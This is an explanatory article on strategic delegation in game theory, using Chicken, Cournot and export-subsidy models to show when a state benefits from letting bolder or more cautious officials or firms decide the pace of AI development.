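# Strategic delegation of AI decisions to less risk-averse leaders or firms

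## What it means to let a bolder agent decide

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone whose aims differ from one's own, so that a rival expects different behaviour and adjusts to it. Economists use the idea to explain how firms reward their managers, and political scientists use it to explain why a country might prefer a hard-liner as its negotiator. It also applies to governments competing over advanced AI, which have to settle who sets the pace of development. Some of the candidates, both officials and companies, fear an AI catastrophe less than the government itself does. Giving them authority might induce a rival to slow down, but it might also produce a faster and more dangerous race.

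In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a rational player may have good reason to choose "irrational partners or agents". If carrying out a threat would hurt both sides, the other side can ignore it, expecting the threatener to back down. Delegating the decision to someone known to be willing to carry out the threat makes it more credible. Schelling's examples include extortionists who employ thugs and sadists as collectors, and governments that conspicuously give authority to a commander of known motivation. He interpreted the American defence treaty with Nationalist China partly in this way, as well as proposals of the time to give nuclear weapons to European governments, which might in some circumstances seem more resolute than the United States.

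A small numerical game in the book shows the mechanism. Column moves first and goes left or right. Row sees her move and goes up or down. If Column goes right, Row gets 1 from going down and nothing from going up, so he goes down and Column gets 5, her best result. Column foresees this and goes right. If Row irrevocably hands his move to a third person who prefers up whatever Column does, going right would bring Column only 2, while going left brings her 3. She therefore goes left, and Row collects 5. Even if Row has to pay the third person 2, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he would get by deciding for himself. The third person only needs to have preferences that differ from Row's and that Column knows. He need not be irrational in any ordinary sense.

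Row in this example is the principal, the party whose interests are at stake and who appoints the decision maker. In an AI race the principal is usually a state, and the delegate is the official or firm that decides on its behalf. A best response is the action that serves a player best given what the other player does, and in a Nash equilibrium every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. The concept matters for prediction because, as Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, if everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to depart from it. Potters and Yang (2019) explain in *Delegation with complements and substitutes* that what the others do in equilibrium depends on a player's own best responses, so appointing a delegate with different best responses changes the others' behaviour too.

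Appointing a bolder agent is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a future action believable by removing or changing the power to choose otherwise. In Schelling's example, a man who would pay $20,000 for a house wants it for $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows of the bet, she can take the $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works by changing the buyer's own payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of the race to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that no realistic commitment to cooperate between states could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Delegation avoids part of this problem, because the state's payoffs can stay the same while somebody else's govern the choice. But the state then has to keep out of the decision, and a state that fears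 for its survival has a strong motive to intervene.

### Delegation for skill, for blame and for commitment

Most delegation has nothing to do with rivals. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, list the usual explanations: the delegate's time is cheaper, he has better information or skills, or appointing him serves as a commitment in Schelling's sense. They add the wish to avoid blame, which they isolated in a laboratory experiment in Zurich. In each group of four, one participant could divide 20 points equally, or take 9, give 9 to a second participant and leave 1 each for the other two. He could also let the second participant choose between the same two divisions. One of the other two could then pay to punish. When the second participant chose the unfair division, he received most of the punishment, and the person who had delegated the decision received almost none.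 Participants delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it wasn't.

The two potential deciders in that experiment had identical financial interests, since both earned 9 from the unfair division. Shifting blame therefore does not require a delegate with different aims. Hiring an expert doesn't either, and the principal would normally want one who shares its goals. Strategic delegation does require different aims, and the rival must know about the difference, because a bold delegate whom the rival does not notice cannot change what the rival does. An expert is just as useful if nobody abroad has heard of him, and a scapegoat only has to be visible to the people who would otherwise blame the principal. A government that puts a technology executive in charge of AI policy may have one or more of these motives, and the appointment alone is not enough to tell which.

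### A game of Chicken

The game of Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. An AI race has this structure if each state most wants to push ahead alone and least wants both to push ahead. Suppose states A and B can each race, developing AI at full speed, or hold, slowing down to make their systems safer. The payoffs are invented for illustration, with A's listed first.

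| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds, A does better to race (4 against 3). If B races, A does better to hold (2 against 0). The same is true of B, so there are two equilibria in which one state races and the other holds, and each state prefers the one in which it races. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each state races at random one time in three. Against such an opponent, holding brings an average of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2, or 2.67, and racing brings 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 0, also 2.67. Neither state can do better by changing its strategy alone, although both race one time in nine.

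Suppose A gives the decision to a delegate who values every outcome as A does, except that he values both sides racing at 2.5 instead of 0. He races whatever B does, because he gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds and 2.5 rather than 2 if B races. B knows this and holds, because holding gives it 2 and racing gives it 0. A receives 4. A could not have achieved this by announcing that it would race, because B knows that A, unlike the delegate, would hold if it expected B to race. As long as B holds, the delegate's different view of the worst outcome does A no harm.

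That last point depends on the example's assumption that the danger arises only when both states race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states and assumes that a country which races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe even if the other has paused, and that the harm falls on both. On that assumption, A bears some risk even if its delegate succeeds, and the payoff of 4 for racing alone must already account for that risk.

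How much A gains also depends on what would have happened without the appointment. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, A gains 1.33. If everyone had expected B to race and A to hold, the appointment raises A's payoff from 2 to 4, provided that B adjusts. If everyone had already expected A to race, A gains nothing. Myerson makes the related point that in games with several equilibria, anything that focuses expectations on one of them can decide the outcome. In his example, two people can each claim a valuable asset or defer, and a shared understanding of who owns it is enough to settle who claims it. Appointing a bold delegate is one way to settle who races, but a widely recognised technical lead might do so with fewer drawbacks.

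Everything so far depends on B holding in response to racing. Actions are strategic substitutes when one side doing more makes it best for the other to do less, as in Chicken, and strategic complements when it makes it best for the other to do more. Myerson's example of a friendly or hostile relationship shows how much this matters. Two players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 40 and the other player gets nothing. A player who hands his move to a delegate known to be aggressive will meet aggression and get 20, whereas with a delegate known to be friendly he would meet friendliness and get 50.

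The distinction runs through the economics of delegation. In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that owners of firms competing on quantity have reason to reward managers for sales as well as profit. It is also not settled that an AI race resembles the game of Chicken. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as a problem of trust, and Roussel and colleagues find four possible patterns, none of which is Chicken.

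### When both states can appoint

B can appoint a bold delegate too. Suppose each state decides whether to do so without knowing the other's decision, and both see the appointments before the race begins. If neither appoints a bold delegate, assume they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each 2.67. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both do, both delegates race and each state gets 0, although each delegate values that result at 2.5.

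| | B keeps the decision | B appoints |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the decision** | 2.67, 2.67 | 2, 4 |
| **A appoints** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Choosing a delegate is again a game of Chicken. Each state wants to be the only one with a bold delegate, but would rather go without one than have both states appoint one. Delegation has moved the contest from the race itself to the earlier choice of delegates.

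The option to delegate can make both states worse off. If they are as uncertain about each other's appointments as they were about racing, each appoints a bolder agent with probability 0.4 in the mixed equilibrium. The expected payoff is then 2.4, whether a state appoints an agent (0.6 × 4) or keeps the decision (0.6 × 2.67 + 0.4 × 2). Without the option to delegate, each state would have expected 2.67. The chance that both race also rises from one in nine to one in five, mostly because of the cases in which both have appointed agents.

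A state that publicly appoints its agent first avoids this problem, because the other state then does best to keep the decision itself and hold. Schelling half-seriously suggests the same solution for road traffic. The first driver to become fully and visibly insured no longer has a reason to avoid an accident, so the other driver must yield, and no company will now insure that other driver. No insurer can stop a second state from appointing its own agent, so the first must rely on the second seeing the appointment in time and concluding that it should hold. Schelling also describes how the timing can go wrong when two people bargain by letter and their offers bind them on signature. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible positions and prevents a sale.

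A similar worry arises when people delegate to machines. They may hand decisions to AI agents because some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that incompatible commitments by several actors could lead to a "commitment race".

### Officials, firms and the sources of boldness

Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker that races or holds. They name this as a limitation of their model, along with the assumption that the harm from losing control of AI is fixed rather than something about which each state has its own beliefs. Strategic delegation concerns both who decides within the state and how that person or company sees the danger.

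In AI policy, the delegates are officials and firms. An official may be a minister, an adviser or the head of an agency, with a say over safety testing, export controls or public spending. A state delegates to a firm that builds advanced AI systems by letting it decide how fast to train them and when to release them. The state may go further and make the firm a national champion, a company favoured with money, contracts or legal privileges so that it competes for the country.

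Schelling gives examples of both kinds of delegate: a military commander, who is an official, and an insurance company that handles a motorist's claim. The company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist can because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents, so nobody had to choose it for its temperament. An AI company may likewise be bold because it would lose customers and investment by waiting, whatever its chief executive thinks about catastrophe.

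A delegate is bold if he gives the harm of catastrophe less weight than the principal does, and cautious if he gives it more. The catastrophe weight, θ (theta), is the delegate's weight divided by the principal's, so it is 1 when they agree and below 1 for a bold delegate. In the Chicken example, suppose a joint race would be worth 3 to A before allowing for catastrophe, and A sees a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would reduce its payoff by 30. The expected harm is 3, so the joint race is worth 0 to A. A delegate who values the joint race at 2.5 counts the expected harm as only 0.5, so his θ is one sixth. Any θ below one third would serve A's purpose equally well, because the delegate would then value a joint race at more than the 2 he gets by holding.

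He can arrive at one sixth either because he thinks the danger is lower or because he tolerates it more. In the first case, he agrees that a disaster would mean a loss of 30 but puts the chance at one in sixty. In the second, he accepts the one-in-ten chance but counts the loss as only 5, perhaps because he stands to gain personally from the race or cares less about the people who would suffer. The two delegates behave identically in the game, so B doesn't need to tell them apart.

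A needs to know whether its delegate is bolder because he thinks the danger is lower or because he tolerates more risk. A delegate with a low estimate may change his mind once he sees the evidence that persuaded A, and A then loses its commitment. A tolerant delegate has already accepted that evidence, so it will not change his mind. But a low estimate may turn out to be correct, in which case the race was less dangerous than A feared. A tolerant delegate gives A no such hope, because he agrees with A about the danger A faces if both states race.

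## Models of competing firms: why owners hire aggressive managers

In the 1980s several economists argued that when a firm has only a few competitors, its owner can earn more by giving the manager a goal other than maximising profit. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, began from Schelling's remark about thugs and military commanders and applied it to a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. Entry is profitable for the newcomer only if the monopolist does not fight it. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so a monopolist known to care only about profit cannot keep it out. A manager who would fight anyway can keep it out, and the owner then earns more than with a manager devoted to profit.

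Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, extended the idea to firms that are already competing. In the first stage of their game, the owners simultaneously decide what their managers' pay will depend on. In the second, the managers, who know each other's contracts, compete. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, treat the three early papers as essentially one model, except that Vickers adds a bonus for the number of units sold and the other two add a bonus for revenue. To solve the game, one first works out what the managers would do under every pair of contracts, and then which contract each owner would choose, knowing this.

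### Two firms choosing quantities

In an example with invented numbers, two firms make the same product at a cost of 12 per unit, and the market price is 24 minus their total output. Each firm chooses how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. If firm 2 produces q₂ units, firm 1's profit is (12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest when q₁ = 6 − q₂/2. For each extra unit one firm produces, the other does best to produce half a unit less, so the quantities are strategic substitutes. When both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 16 and each firm earns a profit of 16.

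Firm 1's owner would do better if he could commit his firm to producing 6 units. Firm 2's best response would be 3, the price would be 15, and firm 1 would earn 18. But only announcing an output of 6 would fail, as an announcement did in Chicken. If firm 2 cut its output to 3, firm 1 would earn most by producing 4.5 units, for a profit of 20.25, so firm 2 would ignore the announcement and keep producing 4.

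A contract can make the larger output believable. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the manager maximises a weighted sum, α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue, which equals revenue minus α × cost. If firm 1's manager has an α of 0.75, he treats a unit that costs 12 as if it cost 9. His best response becomes 7.5 − q₂/2, which is 1.5 units more than before at every level of rival output. In equilibrium, firm 1 now produces 6 and earns 18, while firm 2 produces 3 and earns 9. Firm 1's owner gets the same result as if he had chosen his output first, although the two managers choose at the same time.

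The weight α applies to the cost of production in the same way that the weight θ applies to catastrophe in an AI race.

The owner gains only because the rival reacts. If firm 2 had kept producing 4 units, the price would have been 14 and firm 1 would have earned 12, less than the 16 it earned before. Hidden or easily changed contracts therefore weaken the result. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change the contracts, so that rival managers would eventually learn their terms. They also point out that each owner wants his manager's incentives to be common knowledge.

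### Why both owners do it

Firm 2's owner can write the same kind of contract. Let k₁ and k₂ be the amounts by which the two managers understate the cost of a unit. Firm 1 then produces (12 + 2k₁ − k₂)/3 units and makes a true profit of (12 − k₁ − k₂)/3 on each. Its total profit, the product of these, is highest when k₁ = 3 − k₂/4. If firm 2's manager counts the full cost, the best k₁ is 3, as in the example above. If both owners choose this way, k is 2.4 for each, so each contract puts a weight α of 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on revenue. Each firm then produces 4.8 units, the price falls to 14.4, and each earns 11.52.

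The next table compares that contract with an instruction to maximise profit. It shows the profits, with firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2's manager counts full cost | Firm 2's manager counts 80% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's manager counts full cost** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Firm 1's manager counts 80% of cost** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Firm 1's owner earns more with an aggressive manager whatever firm 2's owner does. The profit is 17.92 rather than 16 if firm 2's manager is not aggressive, and 11.52 rather than 10.24 if firm 2's manager is aggressive too. The same holds for firm 2's owner, so both hire aggressive managers and earn less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best action whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither took it.

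In Chicken, by contrast, a state facing a bold delegate did better not to appoint its own. In the market, two aggressive managers only lower the price, and an owner who doesn't hire one loses even more. If an AI race is like the market, we should expect both states to appoint bold delegates, even if one moves first.

Buyers gain from the owners' dilemma because they get 9.6 units at a price of 14.4 each instead of 8 units at 16. Sklivas therefore describes the outcome as closer to perfect competition than the ordinary Cournot outcome.

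In theory, an owner could escape the dilemma by ordering his manager to produce exactly 4 units, whatever the rival does. The rival's owner would then gain nothing from an aggressive manager, because no contract of his could make firm 1 produce less, and his own best output would also be 4. Fershtman and Judd accept that if owners knew the state of the market in advance, they could settle on such orders and would both prefer to. But they reply that owners do not know it, and that an owner who hires a manager to respond to changing demand and costs cannot also fix output beforehand.

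Uncertainty also limits how aggressive a manager the owner wants. Suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 9 or 15, independently of the other's, and the managers learn the costs before they choose. The weight on profit in Fershtman and Judd's formula then rises from 0.8 to about 0.83. A manager who discounts costs does the most damage when costs are high. A state that does not yet know how dangerous AI will be may have a similar reason to choose a delegate whose views are closer to its own.

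The incentive to distort a manager's goals also depends on the number of competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so he wants a manager who maximises profit. With ten identical firms in the example, each owner would want his manager to understate the cost by only about 1.07, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows indefinitely. In this model, strategic delegation matters mainly in contests between a few large players, such as a race between two leading states.

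### When one firm is stronger, or the manager is

Both owners lose in the example partly because their firms are identical. Suppose firm 2's unit cost is 15 instead of 12. Without aggressive managers, firm 1 produces 5 units and earns 25, while firm 2 produces 2 and earns 4. When both owners can choose contracts, firm 1's manager understates his cost by 3.6 and firm 2's by only 0.6. Firm 2 then produces 1.2 units and earns 0.72, while firm 1 produces 7.2 and earns 25.92, more than it would if neither owner had distorted their manager's incentives.

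Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, reach a similar result for a firm with a better product. In their model, the owner hires a manager who sincerely overestimates how hard the firm's product is to replace and therefore worries less about the rival's output. No special contract is needed. The rival's manager knows about this belief and disagrees with it. When the products are close substitutes and one is sufficiently better, the better firm earns more than it would if both firms had unbiased managers. If buyers value the better product 10 per cent more and the two are very close substitutes (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical), the model's formulas imply that the better firm's profit rises by about 5 per cent and the other's falls by about a third. If the AI race resembles this kind of market, a state with a clear lead might therefore benefit from bold delegates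 on both sides, even where two equal states would both lose.

In the models so far, the owner dictates the contract. Fanti and colleagues instead let the owner and the manager bargain over how much the bonus depends on sales. A manager with bargaining power can push for a larger sales bonus than the owner would choose. Depending on that power and on how similar the products are, owners may then do better to leave sales out of the contract, and the prisoner's dilemma can disappear. They find the same kind of result when a board that is not fully independent of the manager sets the pay. This applies fairly directly to governments and AI companies, since a company that the government cannot replace can bargain over the terms on which it receives authority, and may end up bolder than the government intended.

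The effect of delegation also depends on what the bonus rewards. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) studies market-share bonuses, which General Motors and Ford both used at the time. In the model, these bonuses make managers more aggressive but also harder for a rival's owner to manipulate. The two firms still end up in a prisoner's dilemma, but a less severe one than with revenue bonuses.

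### When firms compete on price

The result reverses if the firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose their products are similar but not identical, and each firm sells 45 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. A unit again costs 12. With managers who maximise profit, each firm charges 23, sells 22 units and earns 242.

If firm 1's owner penalises his manager for revenue, so that the manager acts as if a unit cost 13.5, the manager raises the price to 23.80. Firm 2's manager, who still maximises profit, can now charge more without losing many customers, and raises his price to 23.20. Firm 1 earns about 243 and firm 2 about 251. If both owners choose such managers, both firms charge 24 and earn 252. Each owner benefits from a softer manager whatever the other does, and both end up better off. If firm 1's manager had instead been aggressive, acting as if a unit cost 10.5,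 the prices would have fallen to 22.20 and 22.80, and the profits to about 239 and 233.

The difference comes from the slope of the firms' best responses. In the price example, a firm's best price rises by a quarter of any increase in its rival's price, so prices are strategic complements. In the quantity example, a firm's best output falls by half of any increase in its rival's output. An owner always wants the rival to be less aggressive, which means producing less or charging more. He achieves this by having his own manager produce more when the firms compete on quantity, or charge more when they compete on price. Fershtman and Judd add that owners may push their managers in opposite directions if the firms compete in different ways, for example if one sets a price and the other a quantity.

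Real firms choose both their capacity and their prices. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, show that if firms first choose how much to produce and then compete on price, the outcome under mild assumptions is the same as in the quantity game. AI companies that build data centres first and compete for customers afterwards might therefore fit the quantity case, though only by analogy. This does not establish whether a state will slow down or speed up when its rival speeds up.

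### Subsidies to a national champion

A government can use an export subsidy to produce the same effect as an aggressive manager without changing who runs the firm. Brander and Spencer (1985), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, study two countries with one exporting firm each. The governments set a subsidy per unit exported, and the firms then choose their outputs. Fershtman and Judd cite this work as an example of a principal (the government) distorting the incentives of an agent (the local firm) to influence a foreign rival.

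In the quantity example, suppose country 1 pays its champion a subsidy of 3 per unit. The firm still maximises its own profit, but a unit now costs it 9 instead of 12, so it behaves exactly like the manager who understated the cost by 3. It produces 6 units, and the foreign firm cuts its output to 3. The champion earns 36, but 18 of that comes from taxpayers, so the country as a whole gains 18, compared with 16 without the subsidy. The other country's gain falls from 16 to 9.

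If both governments subsidise, each chooses 2.4 per unit, and each country is left with 11.52. Brander and Spencer point out that a government that gives up its subsidy cannot expect the other to follow and makes itself worse off, getting 10.24 in the example. The two countries together would do best by taxing exports. With a tax of 3 per unit, each firm would produce 3 units and each country would get 18, including tax revenue. The tax makes each firm act like a cautious delegate, but each government would be tempted to break an agreement to tax exports and start subsidising again. Brander and Spencer conclude that international rules against subsidies need regular reinforcement to survive.

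These subsidies raise both champions' profits even though they make both countries poorer. When both countries pay 2.4 per unit, each champion earns 23.04, compared with 16 without subsidies. Each champion therefore has good reason to argue that its country must keep up with the other. Brander and Spencer warn that any plausible national case for subsidies may encourage wasteful lobbying.

The country's gain also rests on demanding assumptions. In the basic model, both firms sell everything in a third country, so neither government has to consider its own consumers. The firm's profits must stay in the country, and a unit of public money must cost the country one unit. In the example, a subsidy of 3 stops benefiting the country if raising a unit of revenue costs more than about 1.11 units, although a smaller subsidy might still help. The government must also be able to set the subsidy before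 the firms act, and the firms must believe it. Brander and Spencer assume this, and suggest that a government may have a reputation to protect. They also note that the case for a subsidy weakens if the country has several firms in the industry. The United States, with several leading AI companies, would fit the model less well than a country with one.

Brander and Spencer also consider the case where the third country can impose a tariff. With linear demand, its best tariff equals the sum of the two subsidies, and it collects 30 per cent more revenue than it would if neither exporter subsidised. Part of the exporting governments' subsidies therefore goes to the importing country's treasury.

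Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, had already applied this reasoning to research, which is a closer parallel to AI development than exports are. In their game, governments set subsidies, then firms decide how much to spend on research, and then the firms compete in the market. A subsidy commits the domestic firm to more research and induces the foreign firm to do less. As in the export model, each country has a reason to subsidise, but they would jointly do better if neither did.

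Some evidence suggests that export subsidies help firms as the model predicts. Desai and Hines (2004), in *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies*, looked at American share prices in November 1997, when news suggested that the World Trade Organization might force the United States to abolish an export subsidy. Exporters' shares fell sharply, especially those of the firms that benefited most from the subsidy. Exporters with high profit margins also lost heavily, as one would expect if subsidies help firms compete for monopoly profits. But share prices reflect a subsidy's value to shareholders, not whether the country gained after paying for it or whether foreign firms produced less because of it.

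### Harm to both sides

In all these models, an aggressive manager discounts a cost that his own firm pays. If he produces too much, his owner bears the extra production cost. The rival firm suffers only through a lower price, which benefits buyers. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would harm both states, as Roussel and colleagues assume, and nobody would gain from it as buyers gain from a lower price.

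In the quantity example, the aggressive manager produces two more units and the rival only one fewer, so total output rises from 8 to 9. If the danger from AI grew with the total amount of rapid development in the same way, a bold delegate would increase it even if the rival slowed down in response. The owner's profit rises from 16 to 18 in the example, so hiring the manager would leave him worse off if the added danger harmed him by more than 2. If both owners hire aggressive managers, total output rises to 9.6 and both are worse off even before counting any such harm.

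Market losses are also temporary. An owner who earns 11.52 instead of 16 can write a different contract next year or try to reach an understanding with his rival. But a state that discovers after a catastrophe that its delegate was too bold may be unable to replace him.

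## Models of AI races: when a bold delegate helps and when it harms

In an AI race, both states may suffer from the speed of either. Suppose that state A develops AI at speed x and state B at speed y, and that A's payoff is

12x − (x + y)²/2 − x²/2

The numbers are invented. A gains 12 from each unit of its own speed and spends x²/2 on chips, electricity and researchers. The middle term is the harm A expects from an AI catastrophe, which is the same for both states and grows with the square of their combined speed. Each extra unit of speed, from either state, therefore adds more expected harm than the one before. B's payoff has the same form with x and y exchanged.

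### A rival that slows down

A does best to speed up until one more unit of speed would add as much harm and expense as benefit, which happens when 12 = (x + y) + x. A's best speed is therefore 6 − y/2. When B speeds up by one unit, A's best speed falls by half a unit, because B's speed makes A's more dangerous. The speeds are strategic substitutes, like the outputs of firms that compete on quantity. If each state decides for itself, both choose a speed of 4. Each then gets a benefit of 48, minus an expected harm of 32 and an expense of 8, for a payoff of 8.

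Now suppose A hands the decision to a delegate who multiplies the harm by θ. The delegate's best speed satisfies 12 = θ(x + y) + x. If θ is 0.5, he chooses 8 − y/3, while B, which still decides for itself, chooses 6 − x/2. The resulting speeds are 7.2 for A and 2.4 for B. A's payoff, with the harm counted in full, rises from 8 to 14.4, and no other value of θ would give A more.

Compared with the race without delegates, A gains 38.4 from faster progress, suffers 14.1 more in expected harm and spends 17.9 more. Expected harm rises because A speeds up by 3.2 units while B slows down by only 1.6. B's payoff falls from 8 to −20.2. B slows down because going faster would now be too dangerous, but slowing down does not protect it from A. Stopping altogether would reduce B's payoff further, to −25.9.

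A's gain depends on B's response. If B had stayed at 4, the delegate would have chosen 6.67 and A's payoff would have been 0.9. The gain also depends on how bold the delegate is, though small mistakes matter little, since a θ of 0.4 still gives A 14. At a θ of 1/7, the delegate chooses a speed of 10.4 and A's payoff falls back to 8, the same as if A had kept the decision. Any bolder delegate leaves A worse off. A delegate who ignores the danger entirely chooses 12, which makes B stop but leaves A with a payoff of zero.

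B can appoint a delegate too. If B's delegate has a weight of θ_B, that delegate slows down by θ_B/(1 + θ_B) units for each unit of speed A adds. A's ideal weight is then 1/(1 + θ_B), which is 0.5 when B decides for itself. If both states choose their delegates at the same time and each makes the best choice given the other's, both weights are 0.618.

| | Speeds of A and B | Payoffs of A and B | Harm to each |
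|---|---|---|---|
| No delegates | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 32 |
| Only A appoints (θ = 0.5) | 7.2, 2.4 | 14.4, −20.2 | 46.1 |
| Both appoint (θ = 0.618) | 5.37, 5.37 | −7.6, −7.6 | 57.6 |
| Both keep to an agreed speed | 2.4, 2.4 | 14.4, 14.4 | 11.5 |

With two bold delegates, each state gets −7.6, but neither gains by giving up its delegate, because it would then get −12.0. With no delegates, each state gets 8, but a state that alone appoints a delegate with the same weight of 0.618 gets 13.9. The appointment game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, as it was for the owners of competing firms.

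The last row of the table shows the speed that is best for the two states combined. If they agreed on this speed and kept to it, A would get 14.4, the same as with its ideal delegate, but with a quarter of the harm. In this example, an agreement is therefore better than a bold delegate, which A needs only if an agreement isn't possible.

### From risk aversion to the catastrophe weight

A delegate may give catastrophe less weight than the state does because he is less risk averse, meaning that a small chance of a very large loss bothers him less. Economists often represent risk aversion with exponential utility, u(w) = (1 − e^(−rw))/r, where w is a gain or loss and r measures risk aversion. Someone with this utility values small gains at close to their actual size but counts a loss of L as (e^(rL) − 1)/r, which overweights it by a factor of (e^(rL) − 1)/(rL). For a risk-neutral person, who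 cares only about the average outcome, r is zero and the factor is 1.

When rL is about 1.26, the factor is 2. Suppose two states at a speed of 4 face a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,600 each. A counts the loss as 3,200, which gives the expected harm of 32 in the example. A risk-neutral delegate counts the loss as 1,600, so his expected harm is 16. His θ is therefore 0.5, which happens to make him the ideal delegate for A if B has none. If both states appoint delegates, the equilibrium weight of 0.618 corresponds to a delegate about a third as risk averse as the state. The calculation works only when the probability is small and the loss is large compared with everything else at stake. Otherwise, risk aversion would also change how the delegate values ordinary gains and costs.

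The factor grows very quickly with the size of the loss. Suppose the catastrophe is two and a half times as large, and less likely by enough to keep A's own payoffs the same. A then overweights the loss by a factor of 7, so the risk-neutral delegate's θ is 1/7, and A no longer gains by appointing him. If rL is 5, his θ is only about 0.03, and A would need a delegate about four-fifths as risk averse as itself to get a θ of 0.5. For disasters on the scale of human extinction, then, a risk-neutral delegate would be far too bold, and a government that wants a moderately bold one would need someone only a little less risk averse than itself.

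Risk aversion also applies to other large losses, including losing the race. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one. If it does not, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would either escape control or let China dominate the United States. The United States regards all these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds the AI. A more risk-averse official would too, because he would multiply both dangers by the same factor. He would decide otherwise only if he minded a loss of control more than twice as much as domination by China. A θ above or below 1 therefore requires a delegate who weighs catastrophe in particular differently from the state. A delegate who is generally bolder or more timid than the state will differ in this way only if catastrophe is by far the largest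 loss at stake.

### A rival that speeds up

B might respond to a faster A by going faster itself. A's progress could threaten B's security, for example, so that B has more need of its own AI for defence. To represent this, let A's payoff be

4x − 6y + 2xy − (x + y)²/2 − x²/2

A now loses 6 for each unit of B's speed. Because of the term 2xy, A gains more from its own speed the faster B goes. The harm from catastrophe and the cost of speed are as before. A's best speed is now 2 + y/2, which rises by half a unit for each unit B adds, so the speeds have become strategic complements. Without delegates, both states again choose 4 and expect a harm of 32, but each now gets −16, whereas each would get zero if neither raced.

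| | Speeds of A and B | Payoffs of A and B | Harm to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegates | 4, 4 | −16, −16 | 32 |
| A appoints a bold delegate (θ = 0.5) | 9.33, 6.67 | −49.8, −55.1 | 128 |
| A appoints a cautious delegate (θ = 1.82) | 1.6, 2.8 | −12.4, −3.0 | 9.7 |
| Both appoint cautious delegates (θ = 1.35) | 2.35, 2.35 | −7.4, −7.4 | 11.0 |

The bold delegate who was ideal in the first race is now very bad for A, because B responds to his speed by speeding up too, and the harm to each state quadruples. A's ideal delegate is now a cautious one who gives the harm 1.82 times as much weight as A does. He slows to 1.6, B slows to 2.8, and both states gain. B gains more than A because it can still go faster than its rival. If both states choose their delegates freely, both appoint cautious ones, just as the owners of firms competing on price appoint managers who compete less aggressively.

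The two races differ in how B's speed affects the value to A of going one unit faster. In both, each extra unit of B's speed adds 1 to the danger from A's next unit. In the second race it also adds 2 to A's benefit from that unit, which outweighs the added danger. If it added only 1 to the benefit, the two effects would cancel and neither state would respond to the other's speed. A's delegate could not then influence B, and A would do best with a delegate who shared its view of the danger. The same would be true of the first race if the harm grew in proportion to the combined speed instead of its square.

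### What a second racer adds to the danger

Published models of AI races differ on this point. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by shifting resources away from safety. Accelerating alone makes a country more likely to finish first, but it also risks a catastrophe that harms both. The harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

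They assume that each government sets the pace and its companies follow. Neither they nor the other modellers named below include a delegate who decides for the state. Every conclusion about bold or cautious delegates in these models is therefore inferred by multiplying one side's harm by θ, and is not a finding of the papers.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the RAND model. The first country to build AGI gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and expects 6. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a one-in-four chance of being first, so it expects 4 and the faster country expects 8. Accelerating therefore adds 2 to a country's expected prize, whatever the other does.

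If the catastrophic harm is 1, both countries accelerate and each gets 5, although each would get 6 if both kept to the baseline. A bold delegate changes nothing, because A would have accelerated anyway and B knows it. A cautious delegate with a θ above 2 would keep to the baseline if he expected B to do so. But B, deciding for itself, accelerates, and the delegate then does too because holding back would no longer prevent the harm. Mutual restraint becomes possible only if both countries appoint cautious delegates.

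*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which competition pushes each side's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) down to the lowest workable level. A bolder delegate could not reduce it further. In that model, falling behind a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. A delegate could therefore be more cautious than the state just by being more patient, even if both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

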